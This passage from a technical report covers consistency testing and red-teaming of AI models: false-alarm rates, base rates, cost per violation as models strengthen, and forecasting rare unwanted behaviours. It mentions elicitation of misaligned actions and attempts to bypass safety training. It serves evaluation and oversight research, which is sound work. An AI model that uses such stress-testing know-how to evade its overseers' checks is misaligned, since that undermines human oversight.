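A tester can still use a conversation to find a weak point, then ask the conflicting questions again in separate chats. Kim and colleagues repeated their ten standard questions in a new session, and DeepPersona's personas gave matching answers 92% of the time, Character.ai's 55% and Consistent LLM's 31%. When they then turned off random sampling and shuffled the questions, Consistent LLM's rate fell to 15%, so sampling noise can't account for its contradictions.

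## How many of the reported violations are real?

A reported violation is real only if the inputs are related in the way the rule assumes and the target's answers break the rule. People confirmed 62% of the LLMORPH violations they checked, but the share varies widely between rules. This share also falls as real violations become rarer, because badly made tests remain just as common.

### Where false alarms come from

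Cho and colleagues found that LLMORPH's false alarms most often came from changes that altered the input too much or too little. For example, a program meant to add a spelling mistake to a question about the capital of Chile turned "capital" into "apitpul", and a model that can't answer the garbled question hasn't contradicted itself.

Changes of meaning can be much harder to see. Fluri and colleagues asked whether armed conflict between the United States and China would cause at least 100 deaths before 2050, and in one paraphrase GPT-4 changed "deaths" to "casualties". Casualties often include the wounded, so a careful forecaster should give the paraphrase a higher probability. The researchers had removed invalid paraphrases by hand but missed this one.

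Sometimes the inputs are fine but the rule itself doesn't hold. Earlier studies of criminal records had asked whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. Fluri and colleagues considered the rule that a worse record should never lower the probability of another crime, but noted that beyond some point an extra crime might lower it. Their main test asked about bail instead, since it is clearly illogical to grant bail because of an additional crime.

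Random variation causes a different kind of false alarm. When Fluri and colleagues repeated questions without rewording them, GPT-3.5-turbo's answers differed by more than 0.2 for 6% of questions, compared with 30.8% when the wording varied. Chance could therefore account for just under 20% of the strong paraphrase violations. In those cases the answers still conflict and at least one is wrong, but the wording didn't cause the conflict, so a developer who tried to fix the model's handling of paraphrases would be working on the wrong problem.

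A threshold that is too low also produces reports that are true but uninformative. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 often gave probabilities in multiples of 5%, and Fluri and colleagues estimate that this rounding alone could create gaps of up to 0.05, well below their threshold of 0.2. The betting score in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* is stricter about small probabilities. Forecasts of 50% and 55% for the same event score 0.003, below the threshold of 0.01, while forecasts of 1% and 5% score 0.016 and count as a violation. A model whose best estimate is 3% could give both 1% and 5% by rounding.

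Finally, the program or model that compares the answers can be wrong. About 31% of the false alarms in Cho and colleagues' question-answering tests occurred because their similarity measure didn't match "unknown" with a differently worded reply that meant the same thing. Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable* that such a measure becomes part of the test, so its mistakes carry over into the test's results.

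Language models also make mistakes as judges. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, asked DeepSeek-V4-flash whether mathematical descriptions of planning problems were correct. When the model wrongly reported an error, it was usually because the description allowed fractions, although the reference solution allowed them too. It reported these false errors as confidently as real ones.

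### What the audits measured

Cho and colleagues found false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the rule and the task. Three rules produced many violations and few false alarms: inserting a word, swapping two things whose relation is not symmetrical, and putting words in a review into capitals, which should strengthen its sentiment. False alarms were most common where the model wrote free text. In natural language inference, which has only three possible labels, comparing the outputs caused no false alarms.

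The rates for individual rules are rough because the researchers drew only three violations at random for each combination of model, task and rule. A rule that applies to only one task was judged on about nine cases. This sampling also gave rare and common kinds of violation equal weight, so the 62% is an average over rules and tasks. The share of real violations among all 99,099 reports could be higher or lower.

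The results are in line with earlier tests of language software. Cho and colleagues list 15 studies, whose reported false-alarm rates range from 0% to 57%, with the highest in translation.

Rules written by language models add another source of error. In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote 3,475 consistency rules for testing ordinary software libraries. The researchers checked the rules by hand and found 77.3% applicable, which left nearly a quarter unusable.

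### Why rare violations make false alarms dominate

Suppose a tester runs 100,000 tests, 1% of them are invalid, and every invalid test looks like a violation. That makes 1,000 false alarms, however good the target is. The number of real violations depends on how often the target fails the 99,000 valid tests.

| Valid tests the target fails | Real violations | False alarms | Share of reports that are real |
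|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,900 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 990 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |

In general, if a share i of the tests is invalid and the target fails a share v of the valid ones, then

share of reports that are real = (1 − i)v / [(1 − i)v + i].

The same test suite can therefore be reliable for one model and nearly useless for a better one. If the target fails only 0.1% of valid tests, at most about 11 of the 100,000 tests can be invalid for 90% of the reports to be real.

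Assuming that every invalid test raises an alarm overestimates false alarms for weak models. Suppose a test wrongly treats deaths and casualties as the same thing. A model that ignores the difference gives the same forecast for both and passes. A better model gives two different, reasonable forecasts, and the tester records a violation. Improving the model being tested can therefore increase false alarms while reducing real violations.

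Invalid tests do less harm when a tester only wants to compare versions of a system. Terragni suggests rerunning a fixed suite after each change to the model or prompt to see whether the failure rate shifts. But because some tests are invalid, even a perfect model would fail 1% of the suite in the example above.

An adversarial search makes the problem worse because it looks for high violation scores, and a badly made test can score as high as a real contradiction. Suppose a paraphrase accidentally reverses a question. A good forecaster might answer 5% to the original and 95% to the paraphrase, which gives a score of 0.9, higher than almost any real contradiction. An evolutionary algorithm would choose this pair as a parent, and its descendants would inherit the mistake. The share of invalid tests can then be far higher among the findings than among the questions the search started with,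 so a tester has to audit the findings to measure it.

### What each safeguard removes

Repeated sampling helps filter out violations that occur by chance, but not those caused by invalid tests. When Cho and colleagues ran each violating test ten times, 21% of the real violations in the audited sample appeared every time, as did 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad change to the input and at most 11% of those caused by a comparison error. The reruns used the same inputs, so a question whose meaning had changed kept getting a different answer from the original. Keeping only violations that appeared in all ten runs would remove most comparison errors but raise the ratio of invalid inputs to real violations.

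A verification call can filter out invalid inputs. The forecasting pipeline uses one to reject question tuples that lack the intended logical structure, and Cho and colleagues let users attach conditions that the inputs and outputs must meet before a result counts. Suppose such a check removes 90% of the invalid tests in the last row of the table and no valid ones. That leaves 99 real violations and 100 false alarms, so about half of the reports are real instead of 9%. The benefit may be smaller in a search, because the search generates more tests from the invalid ones that pass the check.

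People can then read the remaining reports. This is slow, and people also miss things, as they did with the "casualties" paraphrase. But a reviewer who reads the answers can spot a flawed test more easily than one who checks only the questions. For example, if the target explains that casualties include the wounded, the flaw in the test is obvious.

### Rules that are provably valid

A test method is sound if every violation it reports is real, and complete if it finds every violation. Fluri and colleagues mostly used rules that always hold, which favours soundness. They expect that as violations become rarer, testers may have to use less certain rules to find enough of them, and have people or trusted models check the results. But the base-rate calculation shows that this checking takes the most work when real violations are rarest.

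Li and Hai instead proved that their rules can't raise a false alarm. They test optimisation models, which are sets of equations that a solver program uses to find the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. A language model writes the equations from a description in words, and they may run without error even when they describe the wrong problem.

The tests change a number in the description and solve the problem again. For example, a larger budget can't make the best plan worse, because every plan that was affordable before is still affordable. If raising the budget from 200 to 401 worsens the best result from 3,540 to 3,890, the equations must be wrong. Similarly, if a problem consists only of meeting requirements at the lowest cost, setting every requirement to zero should bring the cost to exactly zero.

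Li and Hai compared these tests with an earlier threshold-based method. That method makes an extreme change, such as cutting a capacity to a thousandth of its value, and flags the model if the best result moves by less than 5%, on the assumption that the equations omit the capacity. This can flag correct models, because some capacities don't affect the result. A factory with far more storage than it can fill, for example, may do equally well with less. The threshold method flagged 54.9% of 326 correct optimisation models, while the provably valid tests flagged none.

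However, sound tests miss more. Li and Hai also compared several methods on 132 optimisation models with a deliberate change and 60 correct ones.

| Method | Altered models flagged | Correct models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Provably valid tests | 47.7% | 0% |
| Threshold method | 78.8% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 87.1% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash as judge, one answer | 91.7% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash as judge, vote of five | 93.2% | 11.7% |

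The zero in this table was guaranteed because the researchers picked the 60 correct models from those that had passed the provably valid tests, so the independent evidence is the result on the 326 models. The comparison also understates how well these tests detect errors, because 24 of the 132 changes were either harmless or undetectable by design. The tests caught 58.3% of the other 108.

DeepSeek's vote of five looks like the best method in this comparison, where more than two thirds of the models had been altered. If only 1% of 10,000 models were faulty, it would flag about 93 faulty models and 1,158 correct ones at the same rates, so only 7% of the flagged models would be faulty. The provably valid tests would flag about 48 faulty models and no correct ones. Li and Hai suggest using both, treating the proofs as firm findings and DeepSeek's votes as advice.

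Their proofs also depend on knowing what each number in the description means. In realistic use, a language model has to infer these meanings, and it makes mistakes. Li and Hai examined 562 optimisation models whose best result matched the published answer, and the tests flagged 155 of them. A language model reviewed the flagged cases first, then people checked the uncertain ones, the apparent faults, and a sample of the rest. About 119 of the alarms (76.8%) came from misreadings, such as treating an amount per unit as a total requirement. Another 31 involved models with some other fault, and only 5 identified a real misuse of a number.

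Li and Hai then skipped any test in which the extracted meaning clashed with how the equations used the number. This cut the alarms on models with matching results from 155 to 13. It also meant that the tests caught 15.9% of the models with wrong results, down from 27.6%.

### Counting findings and what they cost

Even when every report is real, counting near-copies of one failure separately overstates the number of findings. In ordinary software, as Terragni notes, a failing test leads to a particular place in the code, so two crashes at the same line are probably the same bug. A language model's violation could come from the prompt or from billions of parameters, and the result doesn't show which. Testers can count at most one finding per starting question, or group questions that fail in similar ways. If a single repair removes two violations, that is stronger evidence that they share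 a cause, but few testers can retrain the target model to find out.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) report each stage of the count in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*. Their method, VeriSpec, looks for contradictions in a written document instead of in a model's answers. They applied it to the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. They split the document into 405 rules, grouped related rules, and had Claude Opus 5 examine each group five times. To report a contradiction, Claude had to describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules applied, and show that nothing else in the relevant context settled the conflict.

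In one reported contradiction, a user asks the assistant to add comments to code that contains a syntax error and to return only the code. One rule is that the assistant should not make changes the user didn't ask for, and another is that code meant for use should typically run.

VeriSpec produced 17 reports. Merging duplicates left 13 distinct candidates, and two reviewers accepted 5. Since only 4 reports were duplicates, at least 9 of the 13 candidates were reported only once, so further passes would probably find new ones. Xie and colleagues say that the number of distinct candidates levelled off at the fifth pass, but the count had to stop there because there were only five passes.

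Running the method cost $55.62, or $11.12 per accepted contradiction. These figures exclude the reviewers' time, which can easily be the larger expense. The last column of this table adds a hypothetical $10 for reviewing each report.

| Method | Reports | Accepted | Running cost per accepted finding | With review at $10 per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriSpec | 13 | 5 | $11.12 | $37 |
| Same groups, no justification required | 221 | 3 | $15.82 | $752 |
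| Rules grouped by section of the document | 8 | 1 | $63.94 | $144 |
| Whole document in one prompt | 16 | 0 | – | – |

Requiring a justification cuts the running cost per finding by less than a third. Including the cost of review, it cuts the total cost per finding by a factor of about 20, because a reviewer reads 2.6 reports per accepted contradiction instead of 74.

The count of five also depends on the reviewers' judgement. In one accepted case, a rule is that the assistant may be polite to avoid worsening someone's concerns about their self-image, and another is that it should not flatter. Xie and colleagues define two rules as conflicting only if no response can satisfy both. A response without flattery satisfies both of these, because "may" permits politeness but doesn't require it. Without this case, VeriSpec found four contradictions at a running cost of $13.91 each.

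## How does the cost of finding a violation change as models grow stronger?

Stronger models usually contradict themselves less often, so a tester needs more tests to find each violation. Each test may also take more computing, because a stronger model often uses more for every answer. In the clearest measurement, giving a chess engine 32 times as much search raised the computing needed per violation about 530-fold. Better testers reduce the computing needed to find a violation.

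The cost of a finding depends on how many tests it takes, what the target spends on answering each test, what the tester spends on writing it, and how long people spend checking the reports. These combine as

cost per real finding = [(T + W)/y + R]/q,

where T is the cost of the target's answers in one test, W is the cost of writing the test, y is the share of tests that produce a report, R is the cost of reviewing one report, and q is the share of reports that are real. Suppose T and W are one cent each, one test in 100 produces a report, a review costs $10 and half of the reports are real. Each report then costs $2 to produce and $10 to review, and each real finding costs $24.

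A stronger target lowers y because it breaks the rule less often. It also lowers q, because badly made tests account for a larger share of the reports when real violations are rare. It raises T if it reasons for longer before answering.

### A chess engine with more time to think

Leela plays better when it searches more nodes (positions), so a tester can vary its strength without changing anything else. Fluri and colleagues did this with the recommended-move rule, under which playing the move Leela recommends should not change its evaluation. Leela scores each position from the viewpoint of the player to move, so an evaluation of 0.30 should become −0.30 after the move. If it becomes 0.40 instead, the gap is 0.70.

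The rule allows small gaps because a game becomes less uncertain as it goes on. Fluri and colleagues estimate this effect at about 1/N when N half-moves remain, or 0.02 when 50 remain. The table covers gaps above 0.25, which this effect is far too small to explain.

| Nodes per evaluation | Positions with a gap above 0.25 | Tests per finding | Nodes searched per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 200 | 40,000 |
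| 200 | 0.3% | 330 | 130,000 |
| 400 | 0.2% | 500 | 400,000 |
| 800 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.6 million |
| 1,600 | 0.06% | 1,700 | 5.3 million |
| 3,200 | 0.03% | 3,300 | 21 million |

The number of tests per finding is 1 divided by the yield. Each test needs two evaluations, so the last column is the number of tests times twice the nodes per evaluation. From the first row to the last, the number of tests per finding rises about 17-fold and the computation per test rises 32-fold, so the computation per finding rises about 530-fold. Because the published yields are rounded, the true increase could be from about 410-fold to 700-fold.

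On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the yields fall close to a straight line. This means that each doubling of the search multiplies the yield by roughly the same factor, here about 0.57. If n is the number of nodes per evaluation, the first and last rows give

yield ∝ n^(−0.81), because ln(0.5/0.03)/ln(32) = 0.81.

The number of tests per finding therefore grows as n^0.81. The compute per test grows in proportion to n, so the compute per finding grows as n^1.81, or about 3.5-fold with each doubling of n.

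A tester can maintain the yield by accepting smaller violations. At 3,200 nodes, gaps above 0.1 occur in 0.5% of positions, the same yield as gaps above 0.25 at 100 nodes. Lowering the threshold this way would avoid the need for more tests, but each test would still use 32 times as many nodes, and the violations found would be less serious. A tester who wants only the worst errors would need more tests as the node count rises. Gaps above 0.75 occurred in 0.03% of positions at 100 nodes, but the random tests found none at 1,600. If those tests covered 400,000 positions, as the main experiment did, the true yield was probably below 1 in 130,000.

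These results describe one engine searching for longer, not a series of better-trained engines. A better-trained network might judge more positions correctly without searching further, so the same number of tests would find fewer violations, but each test would take as much compute as before.

The line may also bend beyond the tested range. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) proves that a sum of power laws with different exponents curves upwards on logarithmic axes. A straight line fitted to small systems then predicts too few failures in large ones. More search may quickly eliminate some of Leela's errors but barely reduce others. If so, the persistent errors would eventually make up most of those that remain, and the yield would fall more slowly than the line predicts. Each violation would then take less effort to find than an extrapolation suggests.

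### Equally strong engines can differ in consistency

Fluri and colleagues also tested two versions of Stockfish, one that scored positions with a small neural network and one that used an older function handwritten by chess experts. They adjusted the amount of search until each version was about as strong as Leela with 400 nodes, judged by matches of at least 1,000 games. The network version needed 81,000 nodes. The handwritten version needed 4.1 million, although another passage of the paper gives 1.4 million.

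They then tested four rules. The first is the recommended-move rule, and the second is that rotating or reflecting a pawnless board must not change its evaluation. The third, the forced-move rule, applies when a player has only one legal move, so playing it can't change the expected result. The fourth, the mirroring rule, is that swapping the two players' positions must not change the evaluation. The table shows how often each version had a gap above 0.25.

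| Rule | Network, 81,000 nodes | Handwritten, matched strength | Handwritten, 81,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended move | 5.1% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Mirroring | 4.7% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Forced move | 2.8% | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| Rotation or reflection | 3.6% | 1.2% | 12.4% |

The first two versions play equally well, but finding a violation of the recommended-move rule takes about 20 tests for one and 63 for the other. The version with the weaker evaluation function and more search was more consistent on all four rules.

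The last column helps explain why. With only 81,000 nodes, the handwritten function played much worse than the network version. It was about as consistent as the network on two rules and less consistent on the other two. Fluri and colleagues take this as slight evidence that the amount of search affects consistency more than the quality of the evaluation function does.

The extra search cut the handwritten version's violations to about a third for the recommended-move rule but to about a tenth for the rotation and reflection rules. A tester therefore can't predict how hard violations will be to find from an engine's playing strength alone. Stockfish's percentages can't be compared directly with Leela's, because Stockfish more readily rates positions as completely won or lost, which makes its gaps larger.

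### From GPT-3.5 to the models of 2026

Language models show the same unevenness between rules. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues compared GPT-3.5-turbo with its successor, GPT-4, on forecasting questions. The table shows the share of question tuples with a violation score above 0.2 and how many tuples a tester would need to check, on average, to find one.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | Tuples per finding |
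|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 1.9, rising to 9.2 |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% | 3.2, rising to 8.0 |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% | 2.4, rising to 6.3 |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 1.5, rising to 1.7 |

GPT-4 improved most on negation, partly because GPT-3.5-turbo often failed to understand "not" or reported the probability of the opposite event. Avoiding such mistakes eliminates a large class of violations. GPT-4 was hardly better on Bayes' rule, which requires four forecasts to fit together. Its lead of ten percentage points amounts to only 5 of the 51 tuples. With more random sampling, GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5-turbo, with violations on 74.5% of tuples against 64.7%.

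Improving a model on one consistency rule doesn't necessarily make violations of the others harder to find. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question before answering both together, negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, so a tester would need to check about 34 pairs to find one violation instead of 9. But paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%.

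Training can have similarly mixed effects. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports consistency scores for Qwen3-8B before and after reinforcement learning on forecasting questions. Average violation scores fell by 75% on the "and" rule, 67% on the "consequence" rule and 33% on paraphrases, but rose by 46% on negation.

Some violations are much rarer in newer models. In Potash's tests, large gaps were far rarer in GPT-6.1 Sol than in the small Claude Haiku 5.5. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its negation added up to almost exactly 1.

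Other tests still find many violations. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) gave 16 models 60 scenarios on topics such as exams, business and health, and asked separately for the probability that a plan would succeed and the probability that it would fail. When a scenario stated the success rate, the models repeated it and their two answers added up to 100%. When the models had to judge for themselves, the sum averaged 110% for GPT-5.4, 104% for Gemini Pro 3.1 and 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sums above and below 100% offset each other in these averages, so the error in individual scenarios can be larger.

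Larger models did not consistently give probabilities that summed closer to 100%. GPT-5.4's total was closer than GPT-5.4-mini's, but Mistral Large's was further away than Mistral Small's. Claude Haiku 4.5's total was above 100%, while the larger Sonnet 4.6's was below it and missed by slightly more.

Cho and Koshiyama tested two other rules on five models, including Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3. The models rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone in at most 10% of tests. But in 27% to 47% of tests, they moved a probability the wrong way as the evidence for an outcome grew stronger or weaker. At those rates, a tester needs on average at least 10 tests to find a violation of the first rule and two to four for the second.

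Other comparisons also don't show steady progress. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) tested whether the probabilities that models assign to words follow logical rules. Larger models were not always more consistent, and models often did poorly on negation and on the rule that something can't be in two places at once. According to the paper, this doesn't make larger models worse reasoners overall.

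Mancoridis and Hitzig published results for three successive OpenAI models. Averaged over their six templates about examples and properties of a concept, disagreement was about 9% for GPT-5, 6% for GPT-5.1 and 11% for GPT-5.2. The samples are small and each model wrote its own material, so we can't tell from these figures which model is most consistent. But they show that a newer version doesn't guarantee less disagreement.

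Testers can also compare a model's stated beliefs with its decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely a patient was to have a condition and, in a separate chat, what they would do. Using the decisions along with the stated probabilities predicted the true condition better than using the probabilities alone, so the models had information that their stated probabilities left out. This improvement was small for the strongest models. The test finds a pattern across cases rather than a contradiction in any one of them, so it needs many patients whose true condition the tester knows.

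### Does longer reasoning help?

For a language model, the closest equivalent of Leela's search is the reasoning it writes before it answers. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao et al., 2025) tested several models with and without this reasoning. Each model compared every pair in a list of 20 items, for example by saying which came first. If a model puts A before B, B before C and C before A, no single order fits its answers. The inconsistency score is the number of answers that conflict with the best order a simple sorting method can find, divided by the largest number possible.

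They also gave models facts about an invented map or family and asked them to work out the remaining relations. Those facts determine the correct answers, so the scores for these tasks are ordinary error rates. In the table, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini are the reasoning models, and lower scores are better.

| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order in time, "Art" list | 8.4% | 3.7% | 4.2% | 14.7% |
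| Order in time, "Ancient" list | 18.5% | 9.5% | 13.7% | 14.7% |
| Order in time, "Recent" list | 4.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 3.7% |
| Invented family, errors | 10.8% | 9.8% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| Invented map, east–west errors | 81.3% | 26.7% | 72.7% | 0.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 was more consistent than DeepSeek-V3 on all three lists. But o4-mini was less consistent than GPT-4o on all three, even though it made far fewer errors on the invented map and family. Reasoning seems to help most when the model can derive the answer from the question. It may help less when the answer depends on dates the model learned in training, and o4-mini may have learned fewer of them.

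Even reasoning models made obvious errors. For example, DeepSeek-R1 concluded that one member of the invented family was both a great-grandfather and a grandmother.

Longer reasoning makes violations rarer and each answer take more computing, as search does in chess. On the "Recent" list, DeepSeek-R1's inconsistency score is about a quarter of DeepSeek-V3's. If R1 also wrote ten times as much text per answer, it would use about 40 times as much computing per inconsistent answer. The tenfold figure is only an illustration, since Lin and colleagues compare the models' answers but not their computing use.

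How a tester obtains a model's answers can matter as much as the choice of model. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning switched off, on 480 pairs of questions. One question in each pair asked whether a label applied to a text and the other asked whether it did not, so the two probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1. The total was off by more than 0.1 in 66.5% of pairs when they used the probability of "yes" as the first word of the reply, but in only 11.9% when they asked the model to write down its probabilities. Finding one violation therefore takes an average of 1.5 tests with the first method and 8.4 with the second.

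*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) scored recent models by the profit a bettor could guarantee from their forecasts and found large differences in consistency. Its results suggest that asking about several events together can make forecasts more consistent, though it tested different ways of asking only on GPT-OSS-120B. It warns that the ranking of models might change under other conditions. Testers comparing costs across model generations should therefore keep the questions, the threshold and the way of asking the same.

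### Predicting rare violations from a small sample

A tester who has found no violation in 1,000 tests may want to know whether 100,000 would reveal one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate this for unwanted replies in general. Their method relies on the fact that a prompt that has never produced an unwanted reply may still have a small chance of producing one.

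A prompt's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that it draws an unwanted reply from the model. A tester can estimate p by sampling many replies to the prompt, or calculate it directly if the unwanted reply is a fixed text and the model's word probabilities are available. Most prompts have a p close to zero, so the danger comes mainly from the few with the highest values. The method measures p for a small set of prompts and uses the results to estimate the highest value in a larger set.

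It first converts each p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. For many distributions, the highest values follow a pattern known as a Gumbel tail, in which ln S(ψ) is close to a straight line:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a below zero.

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the sample. To estimate the highest p among n prompts, they set S(ψ) to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert the result back into a probability.

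Suppose the highest p is typically 0.001 among 100 prompts and 0.01 among 1,000. The tenfold increase in prompts lowers −ln p from 6.91 to 4.61, which multiplies it by two thirds. A straight line means that each further tenfold increase does the same. With 10,000 prompts, −ln p falls to 3.07 and p rises to about 0.05. With 100,000, −ln p falls to 2.05 and p rises to about 0.13. The forecast is that one prompt among the 100,000 would produce the unwanted reply about 13% of the time, although no prompt in the original sample did so more than 1% of the time.

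In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues used the Gumbel method on 900 prompts to forecast the highest p among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all their sample sizes, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

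Forecasts of the share of prompts whose p exceeds a chosen threshold were off by an average factor of about six or seven, while the simpler method's forecasts were off by a factor of at least 2,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on misuse and misaligned actions, not on consistency violations. A tester could adapt it by defining p as the chance that a new set of answers to a question tuple scores above the violation threshold. For a negation pair, 100 replies to each question give 10,000 combinations, which would help estimate small values of p, although the combinations share replies and so contain less information than 10,000 independent tests. A model contradicts itself only occasionally, by chance, on a tuple with a p of 0.01, whereas a p near 1 indicates a lasting contradiction. To estimate how many tuples they would have to test to find a lasting contradiction, the tester could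 forecast the share of tuples with a p above 0.5.

We can't answer this question from the average yield alone. Suppose 1% of the tests in a suite reveal a violation. Every tuple might fail 1% of the time, or 1% of the tuples might fail every time and the rest never. If the tester runs each tuple 100 times, about 63% of the tuples fail at least once in the first case and only 1% in the second.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, deal with this by estimating how p varies between problems. They assume that it follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and choose the curve that best explains the observed numbers of successes and attempts. The predicted share of problems with at least one success in k attempts is then the average of

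1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

over that curve. They also spend more of the sampling budget on the hardest problems, where small differences in p matter most for large k. In tests on mathematics problems and attempts to bypass safety training, their predictions were more accurate than earlier methods.

Kazdan and colleagues criticise the common practice of fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes. The points on such a line often come from the same samples, so they aren't independent, and some are much less certain than others. A small sample may also show only the early part of a curve that later changes direction. These problems affect any attempt to predict the yield on a stronger model from a few weaker ones.

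Both forecasting methods assume that later tests resemble earlier ones. They can estimate how long random testing would take to find a violation, but not how long an adaptive tester would take, because it chooses its questions based on earlier answers. Jones and colleagues note that adaptive searches can find failures too rare to matter in practice and can miss common ones by searching where they don't occur.

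### Can better testers keep up?

Better search methods have sometimes reduced the number of tests per finding by more than stronger models have increased it. Jang and colleagues' improved search for contradictory explanations needed about a thousandth as many statements per finding as the earlier search on the same model, a far larger change than the 17-fold rise in tests per finding for Leela. However, the earlier search was unusually inefficient, and a tester can make such a gain only once.

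In its first run, the genetic algorithm found up to nine times as many large gaps in Leela as random sampling did. If it did equally well with the recommended-move rule, which the researchers didn't try, that gain would offset the rise in tests per finding until Leela's search had grown about 15-fold. But each test would also take more computing as the search grew, so the gain would offset the rise in computing per finding only until the search had grown about 3.4-fold.

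A tester with a fixed budget must choose between many prompts from a cheap model and fewer from a stronger, more expensive one. Jones and colleagues studied this choice with Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that each Sonnet prompt cost 10 to 100 times as much. They used a small sample of each model's prompts to forecast which option would produce the prompt with the highest elicitation probability. The forecasts were right in 63% of 223 comparisons, while always picking the model that won more often would have been right in 54%. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. In one example, Sonnet's prompts improved faster as their number grew, but ten times as many prompts from Haiku still gave the better result.

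For many rules, computing is already a small part of the total cost. Fluri and colleagues' forecasting tests found about 250 strong violations in the two GPT models. These tests and the bail experiments together cost less than $2,000 in OpenAI fees, or at most $8 per violation. Li and colleagues paid $0.076 for 3,360 answers from Jev, a model that replies to yes-or-no questions with a probability. The two probabilities in a negation pair should sum to 1, but in 19% of pairs the sum was off by more than 0.1. Finding each such gap therefore took about 11 answers and cost about $0.0002. At that price, a dollar would be enough to find more than 4,000 gaps, which is more than a person could practically read.

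The next table uses invented prices to show how the costs combine. Unless the table lists a different value, the target and the tester each cost one cent per test, human review costs $10 per report, and 1% of tests are invalid and always produce a false alarm.

| Situation | Running tests, per real finding | Review, per real finding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target fails 10% of valid tests | $0.20 | $11 | $11 |
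| Target fails 1% | $2 | $20 | $22 |
| Target fails 0.1% | $20 | $111 | $131 |
| Same target, but a tester with ten times the yield at ten times the price | $11 | $20 | $31 |
| Same target, original tester, but only 0.1% of tests invalid | $20 | $20 | $40 |

As the failure rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the cost of running tests rises 100-fold, but the total cost of finding a violation rises only about 12-fold. Most of the increase comes from reviewing false alarms. A better tester lowers the total from $131 to $31, even at ten times the price. Writing fewer invalid tests helps almost as much, and it would help more if reviewers were more expensive.

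The balance between testing and review costs changes when the target's answers are expensive. If a reasoning model or an AI agent costs $1 per test, running the tests in the third row costs about $1,020 per real finding, and review is a minor expense. A tester should then spend more on choosing each test.

Training a special tester takes resources before it finds any violations, such as the computing used to train an opponent to capture KataGo's rings of stones. The resources used per violation fall as the tester finds more, but the tester may need new training after the target is repaired.

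These examples combine results from different tasks, because the studies rarely vary the strength of both models. Canale proposes a more direct measurement, counting the distinct failures that a fixed testing procedure finds with a fixed budget in models of increasing size. The two studies in that paper instead measured how much training it took to bring failures below a target, which is the effort of repairing a model rather than finding its faults. In one of them, the computing needed to make text classifiers resist an attack grew as the 0.60 power of their size.

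Canale also warns that a fixed tester may find a shrinking share of a stronger model's failures. A falling count could mean that the target has improved or that the tester is missing more of its failures. To tell these apart, the paper recommends running both a fixed tester and one that grows with the target, and planting known faults to measure what share each tester finds. To apply this to consistency, a developer could train models of several sizes to give conflicting answers on a few chosen topics. If a tester found 80% of the planted contradictions in a small model but only 20% in a large one, a fourfold drop in the number of other contradictions it found would not be evidence that the larger model was more consistent.

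## What does a violation, or a failed search, tell an overseer?

A violation proves that at least one of the model's answers is wrong. The overseer, whoever decides how far to rely on the model, still has to work out which answer is wrong, what caused the error and whether it matters in use. A failed adversarial search proves less, because it puts no upper limit on how often the model breaks the tested rules, whereas a large random sample without violations does. Neither a violation nor a failed search reveals errors that the model makes the same way every time.

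### Narrowing down the error

In an election example from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, and the smallest correction is to change both forecasts to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and the correction makes it worse. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so an overseer can't tell from them which correction is needed.

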